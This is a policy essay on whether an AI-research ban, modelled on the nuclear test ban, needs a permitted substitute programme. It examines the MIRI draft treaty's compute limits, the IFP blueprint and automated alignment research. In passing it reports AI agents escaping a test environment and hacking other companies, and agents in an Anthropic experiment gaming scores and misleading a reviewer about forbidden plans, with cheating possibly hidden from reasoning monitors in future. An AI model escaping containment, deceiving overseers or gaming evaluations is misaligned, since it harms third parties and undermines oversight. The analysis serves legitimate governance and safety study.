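Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a long report on the subject in June 2026. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models were writing 80 per cent of the company's code, and that a typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. These numbers show how much of the coding AI had taken over, but they show less about research, since a programmer can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a person may still have chosen what to build.

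A later Anthropic measure comes closer to showing who leads the research. The company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The level is therefore uncertain, and other companies may not count in the same way. If the figures are accurate, a rule against AI-led research would have covered almost none of Anthropic's research in February and about a quarter of it six months later. The narrowest rule would have allowed all of that quarter, because people were supervising it.

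Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted an autonomous "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. The system handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct its work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, noted that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed someone to intervene. A system that needs help that often isn't close to running the laboratory.

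*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a policy blueprint from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reviews the wider evidence. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The gap is striking, but the comparison group was very small, and Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models.

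It is also unclear whether automation has made AI progress faster overall. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Full automation might only sustain the present trend, or a shortage of suitable data might limit progress. CSET's experts, who met in July 2025, disagreed about how likely a highly automated future was, and some saw AI assistance as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

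Lermen reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The research organisation METR used a simple model to estimate that AI would do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic benefits if investors believe such predictions, but Clark and his colleagues also see the company's internal results before outsiders do. If a government based a ban on one year's practices, the ban could cover a very different share of AI research by the next year.

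### The size limits in the most detailed draft

The fullest draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt AI progress before anyone builds systems able to automate AI research. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

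Their draft uses the third version of a ban. It limits the computing that a training run uses, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
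| Post-training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The lowest limit is just above what a hobbyist might do. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to carry out 10²² operations and almost two years to carry out 10²⁴. The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than these sixteen in a monitored facility. Anyone trying to train a large model outside the system would therefore have to wait a very long time or also break the rule on monitored facilities.

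The upper limit would have stopped work that was already routine. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The rule for post-training covers these older models. Many of them have public weights, so governments could not stop people from using them but could stop large modifications.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the computing used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. The negotiators who set a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests knew roughly what an explosion of that size could do. By contrast, training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year as methods improve.

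The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by an estimated factor of three every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and would then need no approval. A single invention can also weaken a limit as much as years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by an estimated factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth.

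The limits have already loosened in this way. MIRI chose them with the methods of mid-2025 in mind and kept them when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. On the same trend, a run at the upper limit in late 2026 might match one that needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, about as much as DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Regulators could prevent this by leaving newer methods off the list of approved techniques or by lowering the limits. But a treaty that took several years to negotiate would start with limits that allowed more than MIRI intended.

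### Who grants the exceptions

The draft lets the Technical Body, the coalition's expert agency, make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. An exception could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. For runs between the two limits, an exception could make approval by inspectors the default.

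An Executive Council could refuse an exception. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and either could veto. Inspectors from both countries would also have to be on site and approve every run in the middle band in writing. AI developers in each country would need consent from their country's main rival for much of their permitted research, including medical work.

American weapon scientists have never worked under such a condition. They evaluate for themselves whether a subcritical experiment will stay subcritical, and no Russian or Chinese inspector has to agree. This gives other countries little assurance. MIRI's arrangement would give them a great deal, but researchers would have much less independence, and a government could delay a rival's useful project on the pretext of caution.

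The director-general could immediately tighten a computing limit or redraw the boundary of restricted research if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A laboratory might therefore start an experiment legally and have to stop halfway through.

### Controlled research and banned research

MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research, because limits on computing would achieve little if people could keep finding ways to train AI with less of it. The first covers training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs. The second covers ways to spread training over scattered computers or otherwise evade the limits. The other two cover better manufacturing for AI chips and faster or more efficient chips.

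Research on particular applications would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues name medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. People could also keep using existing AI systems, and chip factories could keep running under supervision. The ban might change little for most scientists who only use AI, but it would end most of the current work of people who make general-purpose models.

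A division of the Technical Body would sort all restricted research into two classes, "controlled" and "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Article VIII does not assign any of the four kinds of research to either class, and the division could move the boundary later. So a researcher deciding whether to support the treaty could not tell whether the controlled class would become a substantial permitted programme or remain almost empty.

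The draft is also unclear about how much research it would ban. Its legal text restricts work on training methods only if the improvement is significant or dramatic. But in their notes on the same article, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. Much ordinary research produces small improvements that add up, and it would be legal on a literal reading of the article but illegal on the reading in the notes.

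The research rules apply whether a person or an AI system does the work, so as written they would cover an AI system that looks for better training methods, but enforcing them would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, partly because training needs much faster connections between chips. Finding out what work an existing model is doing is considerably harder. They could set that problem aside in August 2025 because it was not obvious that the models of the time could advance AI research much on their own.

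Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for 2026 make that assumption look weaker. If existing models can lead a quarter of a company's research, a limit on training does not cover a large part of the activity. The paper warns that once such systems exist, governments would have to use more invasive measures to control their use as well as the training of new ones. The July 2026 version repeats the warning but still concentrates on training and adds no detailed rules for use.

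### Safety research under the draft

The plan depends on progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. Other conditions might include strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

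Some alignment work would clearly remain legal. Researchers could study existing models, for instance by examining their weights or testing their behavior, and the list of possible exceptions includes safety evaluations. It is less clear whether new training methods would be allowed, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may also make it more useful and more capable. The draft has no separate rule for alignment and leaves such cases to the regulator.

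The paper is clearer about using AI systems to do safety research, an approach that appeals to developers. OpenAI once had a team with this goal, and it remains a focus of Anthropic's alignment work. A short pause would be enough if AI could solve the alignment problem quickly, but Scher and colleagues argue that the first systems capable of such research might still be too weak to solve hard problems quickly, and that building stronger ones would add to the danger. The systems might also be misaligned, and people would then have to get useful work from AI whose goals differed from theirs.

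This is a sound reason not to rely entirely on automated alignment research, but a weaker reason to exclude it, because existing models can already help with some safety experiments, as Anthropic's comparison with two human researchers suggests. The draft would allow such help, but a company could build a stronger model for this work only if the regulator granted an exception and neither government objected.

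The draft's articles on training and research do not set up a funded programme of alignment research, although the plan cannot end successfully without such research. The draft does commit its parties to support work on better chip monitoring. Scher and colleagues also consider what would happen to people whose work became illegal. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under the draft, officials could interview such people and keep track of where they worked.

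The paper cites a precedent for paying them, the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. The centre paid weapon scientists to do other work, whereas stockpile stewardship paid them to keep studying weapons without exploding them. MIRI's choice fits its aims, since it wants the knowledge of how to build more capable AI to stop growing and has no stockpile that needs the same experts to maintain it.

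Elsewhere, the paper cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits and uses NNSA's handling of secrets as a model for deciding which research to restrict. But its explanation of the articles on AI training and research does not mention NNSA's much larger job of running the research that replaced nuclear tests.

### Two wordings of the same treaty

A different wording appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The computing limits are the same, but its Articles IV and VIII treat permitted work differently.

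| | MIRI paper | Book website |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Technical Body grants them; either council member can veto | Two-thirds of the Executive Council must vote for them |
| Regulator does not respond to a request for a mid-sized run | Run cannot start | Run may start after 30 days, unless the regulator takes more time |
| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the regulator unless a run breaks the treaty |
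| Restricted work on training methods | Significant steps towards superintelligence or dramatic savings in computing | Any gain in ability or efficiency |
| Kinds of AI other than machine learning | Restricted if they would materially advance towards superintelligence | Restricted as a category |

The website's rules make it easier to get a particular run approved. A run is approved if the regulator does not respond by its deadline, although the regulator can extend that deadline any number of times, and China would not receive details of a company's lawful project. The website's research rules are much stricter. They restrict any improvement in the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use", which would include finding a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot. The paper's rules would probably not restrict that work, and the paper expressly encourages research on applications, which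 the website's article does not mention.

In the conference version, Scher and colleagues printed only the main text and refer readers to the 2025 paper for the articles, so it is still unclear which wording MIRI would prefer. They add that their agreement describes what the prohibition in the 2025 statement on superintelligence could look like in practice.

### Preparing for a slowdown

The companies' own employees asked for much less. On 28 July 2026 they published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the following day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist,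 and both companies endorsed the statement.

The statement is very short, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full and supports it. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. It forbids no research, so it needs no exceptions. It proposes no funding for safety research or for anything that might replace automated AI development, and it does not mention nuclear testing or stewardship.

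This vagueness helped to gather signatures, as Zvi acknowledges. One signatory from OpenAI is not in favour of stopping, while a colleague there, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Soares, from outside the companies, complained that the wording played down the danger. The statement shows that many people who do the work expect automation to matter and would like someone to be able to slow it, but not which research they would be willing to give up. A rough count the evening the statement appeared put the signatories at only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

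In its June report, Anthropic said a slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The company thought this would be harder than checking missiles, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Goldstein quotes this phrase and adds that the report never mentions China. He thinks a global pause would be impossible without China.

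In September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. The first two versions of a ban depend on who is really directing the research, and evaluators could help establish that. The three steps do not separate permitted from forbidden work, and they include no research programme to replace the work a slowdown would stop.

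OpenAI has also made its own training conditional on safety. In July its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported another pause, which OpenAI said it would end only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Such a condition could cover human-led training as well as automated research, and the company would have to do safety work to resume training. But the company itself decides when it has met the condition, and it can drop it if a competitor pulls ahead.

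### Moving researchers to other work

The IFP blueprint of 6 August 2026 comes closest to describing a substitute channel. It proposes that experts first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to diffusion (running existing AI for more customers and building new applications) or to research that would make further automation safer. That research would either improve the models or strengthen society's defences against attacks that use AI.

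The proposal is closest to the second version of a ban, although IFP does not call for a ban and does not think present evidence justifies starting to move resources. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines in advance. These would cover thresholds for unacceptable risk, the human oversight that automated research requires, and less dangerous ways to keep improving AI. They would also include plans for moving researchers and computing power while keeping the companies commercially viable.

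That last provision reflects a point the weapons laboratories' directors made plain in 1993, that an institution will more readily consider giving up an activity if it can expect to survive. The blueprint relies more on the market than the nuclear bargain did. An AI company that stopped some internal research could use the same chips to serve paying customers, while Los Alamos could not have sold its skills to the public.

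IFP does want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it sign contracts with AI companies to support priority work, such as by subsidising the computing power that alignment teams use. These subsidies would fund part of what a slowdown would be meant to achieve, though the blueprint does not specify how much of the $84 million would go to them. A company could also accept them without slowing its automated research, whereas the weapons laboratories received stewardship as part of a policy that ended testing.

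IFP's definition of pacing does not invoke stewardship, and its purpose is different. Under IFP's plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today, as long as the most dangerous forms of automation were delayed until safeguards improved. It would therefore be acceptable, and in some cases welcome, if safety research also made AI more capable. MIRI would regard that as a breach of the treaty's purpose.

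In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compares the AI industry to a car with only an accelerator, and welcomes the blueprint because it would add brakes and instruments. He signed the July statement and helps run one of the companies that the guidelines would affect, so his support is some evidence that developers could accept such a plan. But it is easier to accept while the thresholds are unwritten and nobody has to stop anything.

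## Whether an AI ban needs a permitted substitute for the research it stops

The weapons laboratories accepted a test ban together with a funded programme of other research. Whether the makers of AI would need a similar bargain depends on how far the reasons for the nuclear one apply to them. Four claims make up the argument for a substitute channel:

1. The people whose work the ban would stop can block it.
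2. The ban removes knowledge that they need for a task that continues.
3. Other research can supply that knowledge without doing what the ban forbids.
4. The substitute costs less, in money and in risk, than having no ban.

Nuclear testing fitted all four reasonably well. The weakest fit was the laboratories' power to block a ban, because Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 against their wishes. But he still needed their support for a permanent treaty.

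### Who could block an AI ban

In the 1970s the laboratory directors had influence because only they could tell a president whether his warheads would work. AI companies know more than anyone about their own unreleased models, but no government needs them to vouch for an arsenal every year. Their power comes more from money, customers and speed. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading companies as able to alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

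In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, which wants a halt, lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. He says this influence worsens two other problems, society's growing dependence on AI and governments' refusal to accept foreign inspection. But he considers company influence reversible, unlike the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he thinks is almost impossible to reverse.

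A funded research programme would probably win over some of the companies' scientists, many of whom already want someone to control the pace of automated research. It would do less for the companies themselves. Los Alamos needed a mission and a budget, and stewardship provided both. An AI company also needs to sell a better model than its competitors, and a grant for safety research does not replace the income from those sales.

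Governments could block a ban too, and they would be giving up military and economic power as well as research.

### Whether great powers give up weapons without a substitute

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviews arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, by which it means another weapon that does the same job.

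Three treaties seem to be counterexamples to the claim that a ban needs a permitted substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. But germs can harm the side that uses them, and British analysts thought they would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned stationing nuclear weapons in space but not developing them, and few officials thought that weapons in orbit would be much use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look practical.

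One weakness of this argument is that it relies on hindsight. Any technology that the great powers gave up can look unimportant afterwards because nobody went on to develop it. The Soviet Union also violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, so at least one major power evidently thought the weapons were worth having. But the convention is not a counterexample, because it failed to restrain the power that valued the weapons most.

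The convention also shows how permitted research can complicate inspection. Rules against biological and chemical weapons sometimes exempt government work on countermeasures, which serves as a kind of substitute for the banned research. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) lists biodefence among the disputes that helped defeat plans for inspecting compliance. The equipment added to the difficulty because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

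Nuclear test bans fit the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1963 the nuclear powers could still test underground, and in 1996 they kept their weapons and gave up only one way of improving them. An AI ban that let countries keep using existing models would likewise leave them the power they already had, while also holding back their rivals. But a government that expects the next generation of AI to decide the balance of power would want another source of power, and a programme of safety research would not provide one.

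### The task that would continue

After the nuclear test ban, the United States still had thousands of warheads, which went on ageing. An AI ban would also leave existing models in use, but a model's weights do not decay, and an exact copy will behave the same way in thirty years. The way people use a model does change, as users find new tricks to get round its safeguards and companies connect it to new tools. Researchers can deal with most of this by studying the model itself, which a ban on training successors would not prevent. Looking after existing AI is therefore a weak reason for a large substitute programme.

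The case for a permitted substitute is much stronger if the ban is meant to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most proposals envision an end, because broad restrictions would forgo the benefits of better AI. Researchers would then have to learn how to make more capable systems safe while the ban kept them from building and studying those systems, which is the most direct way to learn.

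Before governments could safely lift a ban, alignment researchers would have to establish that a system nobody had yet built would be safe. This is harder than stockpile stewardship, in which the weapons laboratories had to understand a fixed set of designs that had all worked in tests in Nevada. Under a permanent ban, governments would mainly need to detect violations and look after the models they had. The size of the substitute a ban requires therefore depends heavily on whether governments want to be able to lift it.

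### Small training runs

Small training runs would replace much of the experimental training research that a ban stops. Researchers could test a new way of making models honest, study how a tendency such as flattery develops, or build narrow models for medicine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require no reporting or approval for runs below 10²² FLOP.

The spill-over could be large, because many of the ideas behind today's models came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama and DeepSeek, two families of open models, and added up the computing used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computing that trained the 2019 model GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

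The table compares four of them with the limits in the MIRI draft. The last column converts the original hardware into equivalent H100s. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Share of 10²² FLOP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into units | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.09% | 0.02 |
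| Transformer | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the transformer's main calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 6% | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | About 0 | 50 |

Only ZeRO would have needed a monitored facility. The draft's limits apply to single runs, and these figures cover all of a paper's experiments, so the individual runs were smaller still. Stopping such innovations would depend mostly on the draft's separate rules on research.

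Barnett's method probably underestimates how much computing innovation takes. He could count only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing of whether an idea helps large models. The computing used in these papers has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial computing will take 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the draft bans training runs. But researchers who had less computing would learn to use it better.

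*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect that a limit on the size of training runs would slow progress. Some innovations help large models far more than small ones, so researchers confined to small runs might not notice their value. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments in which methods of this kind made small models worse and became more useful as the models grew. But other methods helped at every size, and the paper concludes that hardware limits cannot prevent all gains. If only small runs were allowed, AI would therefore still improve, but more slowly and in a somewhat different direction.

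In 1995 JASON saw little reason to permit nuclear tests with yields equivalent to four pounds of TNT, because they were too small to show how a real weapon would perform. Small AI experiments often do show something about how large models will behave. This makes them valuable for safety research, but it also means that permitted experiments can advance the research a ban is meant to stop.

### Existing models and human-led training

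Studying existing models is the closest equivalent to taking warheads apart for inspection. Researchers can do it without training a successor, and they still have plenty to find in these models. In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents.

This channel has the least spill-over of the four, but it still has some because, as Daley points out, reasoning models can gain new abilities by working on a problem for longer, with no new training. The channel's main weakness is that some dangers may not appear in the models available for study. A fault too minor to attract attention in today's models could become serious in a more capable one. If AI systems did the studying, inspectors would also have to make sure that those systems were not designing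 better training methods.

If a ban forbade AI systems to lead the training of successors but let people do it, the human-led work would replace almost everything the ban stopped except the speed of automation. Companies could keep selling better models, and safety researchers could examine more capable systems directly. This would probably be the easiest concession for the industry to accept.

It would also produce the systems that make the ban hard to enforce, since a better model is usually a better AI researcher. Governments could not easily undo such a step, Barnett explains, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive, and a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it. Inspectors would then have to watch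 small groups of chips as well as large ones. The nearest nuclear precedent is the 1963 test ban, which governments accepted because they could continue testing underground.

### Automated research in inspected facilities

AI systems could also continue doing research inside monitored data centres, on approved tasks and with complete records. This would preserve some of the speed of automation while letting outsiders see how governments and companies used the systems. The member countries might share a single facility. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly on the most advanced AI would need less intrusive monitoring than inspections in every country, but might weaken national sovereignty.

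Inspection can expose secrets, because one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and intelligence agencies at the same time. An inspector who checks what the chips are doing may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or how a company organises its most valuable work. Daley describes a likely loop in which the host withholds data for fear of spying, which makes the other side more suspicious and leads it to demand more access. He wants monitoring systems that can prove compliance and keep everything else hidden, but says that whether they would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

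Even perfect monitoring of the chips would not keep the results from leaking, since a new training method may fit on a few pages. Data from subcritical experiments can leak too, but anyone who stole them would still need plutonium and a weapons factory to use them. Stealing an efficient training method would reduce the number of chips someone needs to train a model.

### A test case from August 2026

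An experiment at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to write rules for this kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

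The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and mostly worked on small open models. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any outcome. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

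On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test with a maximum score of 1 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that produced no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall.

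Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. On all seven faults that the humans worked on, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison favours the agents, since they could learn from each attempt and were judged on the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans could not revise their ideas. However, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that they hardly needed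 a person to set the direction on problems this well defined.

In the test most relevant to a ban, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This does not mean that Sonnet 5 could have replaced Anthropic's own training, which has to deal with many more faults than these ten.

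### Why permitting this work might reopen the ban

A weaker AI system had led part of the training of a stronger one. People chose the faults and the tests, and Anthropic had already done the earlier training, so the process was not fully automated. But it is close to what a ban on AI-led successor training would forbid, and its purpose was safety. Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude does such research better than the best human researchers.

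A limit on computing power would not have stopped the work on small models. The H200 chips in the experiment, like H100s, perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so half an hour on one chip comes to at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If all 1,601 methods the agents proposed had used that much, the total would have been about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of what the MIRI draft allows in a single unreported run.

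The same system could also be used to make models better at programming or AI research. It improves whatever score its operators choose, so they could replace the tests for deception with tests of those skills. Anthropic has published the software for others to build on. The scoring program rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but not methods that increased them. A regulator could require a check for increases too. But the checks in this experiment covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so they could have missed an improvement in research skill.

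Chen and colleagues also found that the agents broke their own rules in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

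A regulator could permit the experiments on small models and forbid the one on Opus 4.8. That would reduce the risk, but it would also rule out the use Anthropic most wants the method for, and the methods found on small models could still help people train large ones.

The channel might also supply less of the necessary knowledge than these scores suggest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI researchers could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with questions that have no clear test and on which human judgement is unreliable, such as whether good behaviour in experiments means that a much more capable system will be safe. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose faults that existing tests could measure.

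Part of the problem is that many studies may share the same errors. Suppose ten studies each have a one in five chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw common to all the AI researchers has made every study wrong, the risk that all the studies are wrong is at least 5 per cent, however many they produce. The weapons laboratories face the same difficulty with ageing warheads.

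### How long a leaky ban would last

A substitute costs money, but the greater risk is that spill-over from it makes the ban useless before anyone has learned how to end it safely. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose that a model able to automate AI research completely would need 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, and that the ban caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Methods would then have to become 1,000 times as efficient before a legal run could produce the model. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, that would take ln 1,000 ÷ ln r years.

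| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a legal run is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 |
| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 60 times | 1.7 |

The starting figure of 10²⁷ is invented. The gains of 3 and 60 times are the lowest and highest published estimates of past progress that Barnett cites, and the gain of 1.5 times is an assumption about what strict limits on research might achieve. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

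Without a ban, a company could train the model as soon as it could afford the computing. Even a leaky ban therefore delays the model somewhat, provided that the permitted research does not speed up progress. Studying existing models and doing small runs with approved methods probably meet that condition. Human-led successor training probably does not, because it could produce the dangerous model directly. Automated safety research might or might not meet it, depending mainly on whether regulators can control what the agents work on and who receives the results.

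### A physical line and a single customer

The zero-yield rule follows a physical boundary, while the limits proposed for AI are negotiated numbers or matters of judgement. The equivalent of a chain reaction in AI research might be the point at which each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the previous one did, but nobody can measure that before running the experiment.

Negotiators can still agree on an arbitrary line, as they did with the 150-kiloton limit, but it would be easier to dispute and harder to keep in place as methods improved. Even with physics to draw on, governments in 1963 had to decide for themselves how much uncertainty to accept. According to Daley, seismologists supplied neither of the figures under negotiation that winter, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

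The weapons laboratories also worked for one customer, the federal government, which paid for their research, owned the results and kept most of them secret. It could stop testing by Livermore and Los Alamos at once and pay both to do other work. AI companies compete for many customers, so each would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. They could also use their permitted research directly in products or in published software such as Anthropic's.

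Competition among AI companies gives a regulator one advantage: a government that doubts one company's account of what its research requires can ask another company, a university or its own experts. In 1987, by contrast, members of Congress who wanted a second opinion on warheads had to ask Livermore to release one of its own physicists.

### The case against any channel

A permitted programme pays people to stay good at the activity the ban is meant to end. Critics of stewardship raised this objection about weapon design, and a large AI safety programme would similarly preserve a workforce that could quickly restart forbidden training. Because the programme would depend on a budget, its managers would also have a reason to ask for larger experiments and more exceptions.

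Civilian nuclear power suggests that a permitted substitute can also help the activity a ban is meant to stop. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that gave up the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An earlier American programme, Atoms for Peace, began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Some of the equipment and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg note that Claude largely wrote that part of the article, but it cites published histories for the point. The same thing could happen faster in AI, where someone can turn permitted research into forbidden research by changing the score that a program tries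 to improve.

The main reply is that a ban with no permitted substitute would also be fragile. Researchers who lost their work might move to countries that are hard to monitor, a danger Barnett mentions. Inspectors would need people who could recognise forbidden training, and nobody would be learning how to end the ban safely.

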